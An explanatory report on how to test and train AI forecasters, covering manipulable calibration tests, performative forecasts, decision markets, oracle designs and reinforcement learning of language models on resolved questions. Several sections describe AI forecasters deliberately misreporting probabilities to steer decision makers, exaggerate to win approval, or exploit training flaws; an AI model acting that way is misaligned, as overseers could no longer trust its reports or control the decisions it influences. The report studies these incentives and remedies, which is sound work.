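Some tests give ignorant forecasters no guarantee of passing, provided the judge may also use predictions about situations that have not yet arisen. *A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) assigns to each theory a set of outcome sequences that has probability 1 according to the theory but is "small" in a topological sense. The theory fails if the actual sequence falls outside its set. However an ignorant forecaster chooses a theory at random, it is certain to fail on some sequences. The proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs an explicit test without that assumption, and a version that rejects theories after finitely many outcomes.

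Olszewski and Sandroni explain the value of such a test with a contract. Suppose the ministry pays a forecaster $1,000 for a theory and fines it $5,000 if the theory fails a test that passes a true theory 95% of the time. An expert expects to gain at least $750. An ignorant forecaster who can manipulate the test can guarantee itself the same expected gain, so it will sign too. If it cannot manipulate the test, it could lose about $4,000, and it will refuse if it judges contracts by their worst case. A more optimistic ignorant forecaster might still sign. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) develops the same approach, judging experts by whether they accept a contract whose payments depend on outcomes.

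For 29 yes/no questions, a complete theory contains more than 500 million probabilities, one for each possible history before each question. No human expert could write these down, although a judge who held a fixed copy of an AI model could query it about any invented history. A worse problem is that the test may take an extremely long time to expose a fraud. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail their test, and say they are not confidently advocating its use.

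### Limiting what the forecaster may claim

Sandroni's proof also fails if the judge already knows something about the process. Suppose the official knows that bans happen independently each season at a fixed rate of either 20% or 80%, and rejects any other theory. If a coin toss decides the rate, the forecaster cannot report the mixture of the two, because the official would reject it. It has to guess one rate, and with enough data it will fail half the time. With twenty equally likely, well-separated rates, it would pass only about one time in twenty.

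Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, proved in general that a class of processes is testable exactly when some average over the class is sufficiently different from every process in it. The best test compares the forecaster with an imaginary one who starts from that average and updates it as outcomes arrive. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, require the forecaster to name a date by which it will have learned enough to make sharp predictions about future frequencies. Their test works for processes that allow this kind of learning, including the standard ones in statistics. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) presents a test for processes in which the order of outcomes carries no information. That test needs unlimited data, and with finite data the impossibility result applies again.

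These tests fail experts whose true theory lies outside the permitted class, and political decisions such as export bans rarely follow a process that anyone can specify in advance. Olszewski and Sandroni raised another objection in 2008, that a judge who knew the process was as simple as repeated tosses of a biased coin could estimate the bias from the data and would not need an expert.

### Testing forecasters against one another

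Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose cross-calibration, which tests several forecasters together by grouping questions according to the combination of forecasts they received. If one forecaster repeatedly gives 40% on questions where another gives 30%, at least one of them will eventually fail, because the events cannot happen both 40% and 30% of the time. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. When such an expert is present, an ignorant forecaster is certain to fail except on a topologically small set of true processes. Feinberg and Stewart put no general limit on how long this failure takes.

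Cross-calibration gives each forecaster a separate verdict and, as *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) notes, does not naturally produce a ranking. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) studies a simpler test, in which the judge multiplies the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened and picks the forecaster with the larger product. This is the same as comparing total log scores, since a forecaster's total log score is the logarithm of that product. If one of the two forecasters knows the true probabilities, the test identifies that forecaster to any desired precision within a fixed number of questions, unless the other's forecasts were also nearly always close to the truth. The judge does not need to know the process that generates the outcomes, or to see predictions about events that never arose.

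Sandroni's argument fails here because the ignorant forecaster has to keep up with a rival who knows which process Nature picked. When tested alone, the ignorant forecaster could pass by reporting an average over the processes that Nature might have picked.

Both results assume that somebody knows the truth. *Manipulability of comparative tests* (2009), also by Olszewski and Sandroni, covers the case where all the experts are ignorant. If the test rarely rejects the true probabilities, each expert can, without coordinating with the others, produce false forecasts that are likely to pass however the data turn out. At least for tests with a deadline, the reason is similar to before, because once the others' strategies are fixed, each ignorant expert in effect faces a randomized test of a single forecaster. Feinberg and Stewart have a stricter version of cross-calibration that two ignorant forecasters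 can pass together only on a small set of sequences, but it also fails some true experts. It also assumes that the forecasters cannot coordinate their random choices, which two copies of one AI model could easily do by using the same random seed.

### What a win over a rival proves

The official can learn little from a score alone about how much the forecaster knows. An average log score of −0.50 is the best possible if nobody could honestly give a more confident forecast than 80% or 20%, but it is poor if the evidence would have supported 95%. Foster and Vohra considered a test that passes a forecaster whose log score reaches the best achievable level, but the judge would have to know that level beforehand. They concluded that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot validate a single forecaster.

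However, a comparison needs a minimum winning margin, because Pomatto shows how an ignorant forecaster can almost always beat a fixed benchmark whose forecasts are known in advance. With ten yes/no questions, there are 1,024 possible sequences of answers. The ignorant forecaster picks one at random, gives it zero probability, and spreads the probability the benchmark gave it over the others. It then beats the benchmark very slightly unless that sequence occurs, so it wins at least 1,023 times in 1,024.

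The official can defeat this trick by requiring the forecaster's product of probabilities to be at least twenty times the benchmark's. If the benchmark's probabilities are correct, the ratio of the two products averages at most 1 over the possible outcome sequences, so no strategy has more than a one in twenty chance of reaching 20. In log scores, the required total lead is 3.0. A system that gives well-founded forecasts of 80% or 20% gains an average of about 0.19 per question over a benchmark of 50%, so its average lead reaches 3.0 after about sixteen questions. Sandroni's theorem doesn't apply to this rule because the rule would fail a true expert who agreed with the benchmark.

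Even a large lead over a benchmark proves only that the forecaster knew something not reflected in the benchmark. If bans happen in one season out of ten, anyone who forecasts 10% every time will soon be far ahead of a benchmark that is always 50%. The benchmark should therefore be the best forecast the official could get without the system.

The rivals must also forecast without seeing each other's answers. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows how to improve on another forecaster without any expertise. A copycat replaces each of the rival's forecasts with how often the event happened when the rival gave that forecast before. If events followed the rival's 70% forecasts only 40% of the time, the copycat learns to say 40%, and its Brier score on those questions ends up 0.09 better than the rival's. The official can prevent this by collecting all the forecasts before revealing any.

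### How much of this applies to AI forecasters

Some of the procedures for producing calibrated forecasts are very simple, and a developer needs only past outcomes to correct a model's stated probabilities. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that an AI system knows more than the judge. Poor calibration is more informative, and a judge can detect it without expertise in the subject. Foster and Vohra quote Tetlock's finding that optimistic pundits gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, while pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

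Sandroni's and Shmaya's theorems are a more remote threat because they prove only that a passing strategy exists, and finding it may be impractical. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Lance Fortnow and Vohra in which the outcomes can encode a large number followed by its factors. The judge can run the test quickly, but an ignorant forecaster could be sure of passing only if it could factor large numbers efficiently, which computer scientists consider unlikely. An AI system also seems unlikely to learn such a strategy by accident when its training rewards a proper score instead of a pass.

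The theorems also assume that the judge has no background knowledge and that the fraud must pass on every sequence, including those designed to make the fraud fail. The official is in a better position, because exporting countries don't set trade policy to make forecasts fail and the ministry knows roughly how often bans occur. The official can also ask for all the forecasts before any question resolves, which removes the feedback that the calibration procedures depend on. But an honest expert could then look badly calibrated too, if most of the answers depended on one drought.

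## Theory of forecasts that change what they predict

The proof that proper scoring rules reward honesty assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. A forecast is performative if announcing it changes the probability of what it predicts. For example, a higher forecast of an export ban may lead the ministry to buy more grain, which makes a ban more likely. The AI system can then improve its score either by learning more about the exporter or by choosing a forecast that makes the exporter easier to predict.

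When a forecast can change what it predicts, an honest forecast is a fixed point, meaning a probability that is still accurate after it is announced. Suppose the chance of a ban is 80% if the system forecasts 80%, and moves by 0.2 percentage points for every point the forecast moves. Then 80% is a fixed point, but 90% is not, because forecasting 90% raises the true chance only to 82%.

A fixed point always exists if the true chance responds smoothly to the forecast, but a sudden response can eliminate it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified epidemic as an example. Policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak and any other forecast lets it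 happen, so no forecast can be correct.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate

Even when a fixed point exists, reporting it usually does not get the best score. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with a single fixed point where a different report scores better. They also showed that if the forecast's influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never a fixed point.

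The reason is that an honest forecaster expects a better score on a near-certain event than on a toss-up. In the wheat example, an honest forecast of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.16. Saying 90% raises the true chance to 82%, and the expected score improves to 0.82 × 0.01 + 0.18 × 0.81 = 0.154. The forecast is now eight points too high, but the system gains more from making the ban more likely than it loses from the inaccuracy.

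In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and depositors read it before deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the true probability becomes

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The second term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so those are the fixed points. The example uses the quadratic score, which for yes/no events is one minus twice the Brier score, so higher is better.

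| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Announcing a 100% chance of a run gets the best expected score. A system that maximizes its score will therefore announce 100% and very probably cause a run, even though announcing 10% would have been accurate and left the bank fairly safe. Its record would look excellent because nearly all the runs it announced would happen. The log score rules out announcing 100%, but the best report under it is still about 97%, which makes the true chance of a run about 94%.

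### How large the error can be

The size of the error depends on the forecast's influence and on the convex curve G behind the scoring rule. Let f(p) be the true chance after the forecaster announces p, and let the influence f′(p) be the number of points by which the true chance moves for each point of the forecast. The expected score is the height at f(p) of the tangent drawn at p, or G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p). Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the error of the best report:

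p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

If the best report is 0% or 100%, the right-hand side is an upper limit on the size of the error. The slope G′ measures how much the forecaster gains by pushing the event towards certainty, and the curvature G″ measures the penalty for misreporting.

For the Brier score, the error is the influence times the report's distance from 50%. In the wheat example, this is 0.2 × 0.4, or eight points. With an influence of 0.2, the error is at most ten points under the Brier score and about 4.5 points under the log score.

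For yes/no events, a judge who knows an upper limit on a forecast's influence on the outcome can make the error as small as desired. If G(p) is the exponential curve e^(Kp), then G′/G″ is 1/K, so a large K keeps the best report close to the truth. With an influence of 0.2, K = 20 keeps the error within one percentage point. But the penalty for a small misreport is then about nine million times as large near 90% as near 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a guarantee has uneven penalties, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. They warn that a model trained on such a rule may forecast poorly where the penalties are small.

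The exponential rule also does not make the forecaster indifferent between fixed points. In the bank example, a large K would favour a report close to 90%, and the mirror-image rule would favour one close to 10%. A judge would need to know which direction was safer before choosing the rule.

With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. If the official distinguishes between a ban, an export tax and free trade, the convex curve becomes a surface with contour lines, and honest forecasts along each line earn the same expected score. A forecaster can shift its report along a contour, and if this pushes the true probabilities towards a higher-scoring region, the forecaster scores better by misreporting. When the forecast's influence is small, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

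Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random linear influences on events with five outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished. Under the quadratic score, the distance between the best report and the true probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. Real influences might be much weaker than the simulated ones, so the simulation shows only that large errors can occur without a specially constructed example.

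### Forecasts used to choose an action

The official may want to know what will happen under each policy. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another happens, such as the chance that bread prices stay stable if the ministry buys early. A decision market collects such forecasts by running one prediction market for each possible action, and uses a rule to choose an action based on the prices.

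Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how a forecaster can exploit this arrangement, and Hudson (2024) repeats their example in *Joint Scoring Rules*. In terms of the wheat problem, suppose prices stay stable with probability 50% if the ministry buys early and 25% if it waits, and the official always picks the option with the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the official buys early and the forecaster's expected log score is −0.69. If the forecaster falsely says 20% for buying early and honestly says 25% for waiting, the official waits and the expected score rises to −0.56. Nobody scores the false 20%, because the ministry doesn't buy early. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* describes the same weakness in markets, where bets on an action that nobody takes are void, so traders can manipulate them at no cost.

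Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) attributes the failure to the fact that the recorded answer depends on the report when the official follows the advice and sees only the result of the chosen action.

Chen and colleagues restored the incentive for honest forecasts in 2011 by having the decision maker give every action some chance and divide the score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the official takes the better-looking option 95% of the time and the other 5%. The forecast for the less likely option counts twenty times as much when it is scored, so on average each forecast counts once. An honest forecaster expects a total Brier penalty of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375, whichever option the official favours. Saying 20% for buying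 early raises the penalty to 0.5275, with no offsetting gain. The division is necessary because ordinary scores can still reward false forecasts when the official randomizes, as Boeken and colleagues proved.

The disadvantage is that the official must sometimes deliberately take the worse action. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that the random rule can come close to always taking the best action. However, Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to a sufficiently bad action, however small its probability, may not know the exact probabilities they are using, and would need enormous amounts of data to train a model on very rare choices. The method is better suited to decisions where a random choice does little harm. *Replication Markets* (2020) proposes giving each scientific study a 5% chance of a replication attempt and multiplying payoffs by twenty for the studies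 selected.

Another solution is to pay the expert in proportion to the value the ministry obtains, so that both want the same action. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies this approach for an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its outcome. But the ministry must put a value on every outcome, which is difficult, and Hudson points out that the scheme can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or can honestly report. Pay based only on results also lets the expert give false probabilities that lead to the right action. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small bonus based on a proper score. If the ministry knows that its options always differ in value by more than some amount, a bonus smaller than that amount rewards accurate probabilities without making it worthwhile to recommend a worse action.

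### When the forecaster wants approval

An AI system might also benefit if the ministry approves a particular action. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study a system that states the probability that its proposed action will succeed, is scored with a proper scoring rule, and gains something extra if the overseer approves. They prove that, if the extra gain is not too large, the system does better by misreporting under the overseer's best approval rule.

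They also found that the overseer can correct for the exaggeration by setting a higher bar. Suppose the ministry wants to approve actions with at least a 60% chance of success, and approval is worth as much to the system as a 0.04 improvement in its expected Brier score. If the ministry sets the bar at 60%, a system that believes the chance is 45% will claim 60%, because the lie worsens its expected score by only 0.15² = 0.0225. If the ministry sets the bar at 80%, a system that believes the chance is 60% breaks even by claiming 80%, because the lie worsens its expected score by 0.2² = 0.04. The system will therefore clear the 80% bar if it believes the chance is above 60%, but not if it believes the chance is lower.

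The ministry then makes the right decisions, but every system whose true probability estimate is between 60% and 80% reports 80%, so the ministry can no longer distinguish between those estimates. The ministry must also know how much the system values approval relative to its score. For a trained model, nobody may know this, or whether the model values either. The system must also be scored when the ministry refuses approval, so someone must find out whether the action would have succeeded.

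### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

A more radical remedy is to reward the forecaster only when its forecast could not have influenced anyone. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes this for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. With some small probability, an automatic process hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads the answer. It can earn a reward only when its answer is hidden, so its best answer is what it expects to happen if nobody reads its forecast.

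A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is useful for warnings. An ordinary oracle that predicts a disaster may get a bad score because people prevent it, whereas an oracle that makes this kind of forecast gets a good score for describing the disaster that would have happened. But once an official reads the forecast and acts on it, it no longer describes the official's situation. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of its original level plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, the network learned to predict 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The fixed point, where the published forecast would match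 the resulting profit, was 10.5.

The design works only if the oracle cannot manipulate the scoring process and someone can still find out the answer to the question when the forecast is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment in the hidden cases too. The official also could not ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's forecast is hidden, because the first oracle might then predict the effects of the second one's forecast.

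Building a record this way is slow. If the process hides 1% of forecasts, it would take about 2,900 forecasts to get the 29 scored questions needed to tell an 80% forecaster from a 50% one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the hidden cases occur only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning.

### Audits

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers fining experts for misreporting, with an expected fine that grows with the gap between the forecast and the probability before the forecast. Chan proves that for any strictly proper score and two simple kinds of influence, no fine of this type makes honesty exactly optimal unless the true probability is 0%, 50% or 100%. Larger fines reduce the error, however. In the wheat example, the best report without audits is ten points above the fixed point. An expected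 fine of 0.6 times the squared gap would halve that error to five points, and reducing it to one point would take a fine nine times as large.

Paying the expert a flat fee removes the problem, because the expert can then affect only the fine. But an auditor who can tell how far a forecast was from the truth already has most of the knowledge the official wanted to buy. Chan acknowledges that the model assumes the true probability is known, and that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

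### Making predictors compete

Hudson scores two or more predictors on the same conditional forecasts and gives each its own proper score minus the average score of the others. Steering the official towards an easier question improves every predictor's proper score equally, so no predictor gains from it.

Suppose two predictors both know the true chances of stable prices, 50% for buying early and 25% for waiting, and the official uses the more optimistic forecast for each option. If both falsely say 20% for buying early, the official waits and both score zero. If one says 50% instead, the official buys early, and the honest predictor expects a better Brier score than its rival (0.25 against 0.34), so the shared lie is unstable. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the official takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it. He also proved that no other kind of scoring rule that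 treats all outcomes alike can achieve this. The official need not value outcomes or take bad actions at random. Forecasts for the rejected options may still be somewhat inaccurate.

The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, which is a serious limitation when one is better informed. Suppose the official averages two predictors' forecasts for each option. Only one predictor knows that waiting has a 25% chance, while its rival says 50% for both options. If the informed predictor is honest, the official buys early and both predictors score zero. If it says 20% for buying early, the averages are 35% for buying early and 37.5% for waiting, so the official waits. The informed predictor then expects to beat its rival by 0.0625, even though it has steered the ministry to the worse option. Hudson lists unequal information as a problem for future work.

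### Removing the reward for easy questions

Boeken and colleagues address the incentive more directly by subtracting an estimate of how unpredictable the outcome was. If the ministry uses the same forecast in many similar cases, it can compare the forecast with the observed frequency. Suppose the forecaster said that waiting would work 60% of the time, and it worked in 8 of 20 cases. The squared gap is 0.2² = 0.04. Subtracting 0.4 × 0.6 / 19, or about 0.013, to correct for chance leaves a penalty of about 0.027. An accurate forecast has an expected penalty of zero however unpredictable the event is, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the official toward an option that is easier to predict.

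This requires at least two comparable cases for each action, so it cannot score a forecast about a unique crisis. It also does not penalize false forecasts for actions the official never takes.

Conditional forecasts can also solve the epidemic problem, assuming the chance of an outbreak given social distancing does not depend on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be hard to justify. It fails if the forecast affects the outcome other than through the action, such as when grain traders read the ministry's forecasts and buy wheat themselves. Hudson adds that the action must be specific enough, because if "buying early" leaves the quantity open, the forecast can still influence how much the ministry buys.

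### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

Developers can also train a model to match the outcomes without rewarding it for changing them. Oesterheld and colleagues describe repeated retraining, in which each new forecast is the best response to the outcomes that the previous forecast produced. If the forecasts converge, they converge to a fixed point. In the bank example, starting at 50% leads first to 47.6% and eventually to 10%, while starting at 70% leads first to 71.8% and eventually to 90%. Both final forecasts are honest, but the starting forecast determines whether the bank ends up fairly safe or very likely to face a run.

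Training on questions that have already resolved has a similar advantage, because the model's forecasts cannot change the past. Hudson describes several ways manipulation could still appear. A model might learn to compare possible forecasts by their expected scores, developers might keep whichever models score best in live use, or a model trained on historical data might start exploiting its influence after deployment.

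Hudson tested the zero-sum method on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded each network for its effect on the decision maker's choice. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy improved on both measures and the decision maker did better. In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Making two different predictions from the same network compete reduced the manipulation further and faster than only removing the reward for it.

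Neither Hudson nor Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their method on a language model, and Boeken and colleagues tested theirs only on synthetic data. Hudson's networks learned to manipulate because training gave them a signal of how each forecast affected the decision. Language models trained on resolved questions receive no such signal, so these experiments provide little evidence about how often they would learn to manipulate.

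## Experiments that train language models on resolved outcomes

Developers can use a scoring rule to train a forecaster as well as to grade one. Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on thousands of resolved questions, rewarding each forecast by its score. The models' scores improved in nearly all of these experiments, and better calibration accounts for a large part of the gain. Some of the experiments also showed that developers can easily lose the guarantee of honest reporting, because one step in a popular training algorithm makes a proper scoring rule improper.

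### The training loop

Most of the experiments use a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training models on mathematics problems. In forecasting, one round of training has five steps:

1. The developer picks a resolved question, such as whether an exporter banned wheat sales last spring, and a date before anyone knew the answer.
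2. The model receives only information from before that date.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and a probability several times. Its wording is partly random, so the forecasts differ.
4. The developer looks up the outcome and scores each forecast with a proper scoring rule.
5. The developer subtracts the group's average score from each score, then adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind above-average forecasts more likely and the rest less likely.

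Suppose the model gives four forecasts and the true chance of a ban was 80%. With the sign of the Brier score reversed, so that higher is better, the forecasts compare with the group average as follows:

| Forecast | If the ban happens | If it does not | Average over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.025 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.005 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.015 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | +0.005 |

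If the ban happens, training reinforces the 90% forecast most, even though 80% was correct. The correct forecast scores highest only on average, so the model must train on many questions.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this noise matters. Levy took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability. A small model got about 75% of the problems right when its reward depended on the answer itself. When Levy drew a random "yes" or "no" with that probability and based the reward on the draw, the model got about 65% right after 512 problems, which was no better than when the reward depended only on correct formatting. Levy's models also failed to learn from real resolved questions and ended up answering 50% to every question. However, Levy later wrote that these experiments had kept the faulty step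 in GRPO, which weakens their results.

One way to reduce the noise is to replace the single outcome with an average over similar cases. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to give win probabilities during American football games. Rewarding it by who won each game failed, but rewarding it by how often teams had won from similar positions made it as well calibrated as the betting market. This works for football because similar positions recur often, but questions about export bans seldom have many similar past cases.

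### Backtests and leakage

A developer who needs thousands of answers can't wait months for each batch. Developers usually run a backtest instead, using questions that have already resolved and hiding later information from the model. A language model's training data end at some date, so they don't cover events after it. A backtest can be worthless if information from after the forecast date still reaches the model, which is called leakage.

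The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A backtest in 2025 could include this question only if the answer was "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. Using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test avoids it. Questions written from news reports have a related problem, because the reports mostly cover things that happened. On one such set of yes/no questions, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

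Search engines leak far more, even with a date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages dated before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. Some publishers had updated old pages, and others had put the wrong date on them. A 2016 article about North Korean missiles mentioned a December 2023 launch in its sidebar. Omissions could also reveal the answer, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

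El Lahib and colleagues then had a language model forecast 93 questions for which the search had revealed the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the most revealing ones. An official who saw only the second score would mistake a system barely better than a coin toss for an excellent forecaster. The effect on a typical set of questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose questions with severe leaks.

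Developers can search a frozen archive of old news instead of the live web. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps live search but adds four protections: a date filter, a second model that removes pages containing later information, date limits on data tools, and a block on sites that publish the answers. Paleka and colleagues warn that later information can still leak past date filters, because search engines use later data to rank old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

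The model's training data may also include information from after its stated cutoff date. Companies publish these dates to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, and do not promise that the training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend treating only the model's release date as a firm limit.

Leaked answers can also harm training. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes generating questions from news articles with one language model and filtering them with another. More than 40% of the questions that passed the first filters contained the answer. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made the forecasting model worse, possibly because it learned to rely on clues that real questions lack.

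### Results from training on past questions

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes/no questions generated from news, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The model made four forecasts for each question, and training rewarded those with above-average log scores. They then tested it on 500 generated questions and 293 human-written ones from Metaculus, all with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards. Calibration error here means the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

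| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven forecasts from the same model | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

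Taking the median of several forecasts barely helped, so training did more than smooth out random variation. The trained model also beat a much larger one on every measure, including the log score.

However, the model was a very poor forecaster before training. Its average log score on the Metaculus questions was −0.721, worse than the −0.693 it would have got by always saying 50%. If the untrained model's calibration gap was about the same at every level of confidence, better calibration accounts for a little over half of the improvement in Brier score. A developer might get that part more easily by adjusting the untrained model's probabilities to fit past outcomes, but Turtel and colleagues did not test this. They also compared the trained model only with other language models. If about 23% of the Metaculus questions resolved "yes", a forecaster who always gave that base rate would also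 have had a Brier score of 0.179.

The model may also have seen some of the test answers in its original training data. Turtel and colleagues state that all the training events came after the model's knowledge cutoff, but *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* notes that Qwen3 models have no official cutoff and came out in April 2025. By Paleka and colleagues' standard, test questions from February and March 2025 are not safe from leakage. Memorized answers probably don't explain much of the result, since the untrained model did so badly. Turtel and colleagues also have a commercial interest in good results, because they work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the method.

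*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, includes a tougher comparison. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 100,000 generated questions and on questions from Polymarket, where people bet real money on events. On 1,265 later Polymarket questions, the model's Brier score improved from 0.215 before training to 0.190 after training, when it combined seven forecasts. OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time, scored 0.202. Market prices at the same moments scored 0.151, so training closed less than half of the gap between the model and human bettors.

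### How a proper rule becomes improper

Standard GRPO also divides the difference between each forecast's score and the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This keeps adjustments to the model similar in size on easy and hard math problems, but in forecasting it cancels much of the penalty for overconfidence.

In the wheat example, the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.057 if the ban happens and 0.168 if it does not. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the rewards and penalties by about 18 if the ban happens, but only by about 6 if it does not, which is the case where the confident forecasts do badly.

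| Forecast | Average reward without division | Average reward with division |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.025 | −0.94 |
| 70% | +0.005 | −0.11 |
| 80% | +0.015 | +0.42 |
| 90% | +0.005 | +0.64 |

The best forecast is now 90%, although the true chance is still 80%. The model will shift towards 90%, the next group of forecasts will be higher, and this will repeat. When the forecasts in a group are close together, the division removes almost all information about how much each one gained or lost, so a higher forecast gains about as much when the event happens as it loses when it doesn't. For any event with a chance above 50%, raising the forecast is then rewarded on average, all the way to 100%. For less likely events, the model drifts towards 0%. The log score has the same problem.

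Bereket and Leskovec (2025) identified this flaw in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* and demonstrated it in two experiments. In a simulation with 20 types of question, each with its own fixed probability, standard GRPO drove forecasts to the lowest or highest value allowed. The calibration error was 0.239 with standard GRPO and 0.002 without the division. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The share of forecasts on the right side of 50% was almost the same (67% and 68%), so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the problem.

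Turtel, Franklin and colleagues saw the same drift on real events. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the probability range, compared with 7.9% without the division. Some events are nearly certain, so extreme forecasts are not always mistakes. But this model often gave exactly 0% or 100%, and in one case gave 100% while writing that it might be missing something. Without the division, the model sometimes mixed Chinese into its English or wrote gibberish, which the researchers reduced by adding penalties for such text.

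Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with more than two answers. They proved that the division makes training behave as if each answer's probability had been divided by the spread of the scores when that answer is correct. With several answers, this can make forecasts too cautious as well as too confident, or move probability from one answer to another. In their tests, the division worsened both the Brier and log scores, whichever one they used for training, and left accuracy about the same.

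The theorem that proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts therefore covers only part of a training method. A developer can truthfully say that it rewarded a model with the Brier score and still have trained the model to exaggerate. An official choosing between systems should ask for calibration results on new questions as well as the name of the scoring rule.

### Rewarding correct answers, honest confidence, or both

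A yes/no question gives the model a possibility to consider, but an official may want to know which country will restrict exports next. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trains models on open-ended questions like this, where the model gives one answer and the probability that it is correct. The researchers generated 745,000 questions from about 248,000 news articles and kept 52,183 after filtering.

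The experiment compared three rewards. Rewarding only correct answers made the model so overconfident that it would have scored better by giving every answer a probability of zero. A reward based on the Brier score fixed the calibration but discouraged guessing, and about 40% of the time the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence. Adding the two rewards reduced this to about 4%, gave the highest accuracy, and kept the Brier score equally good.

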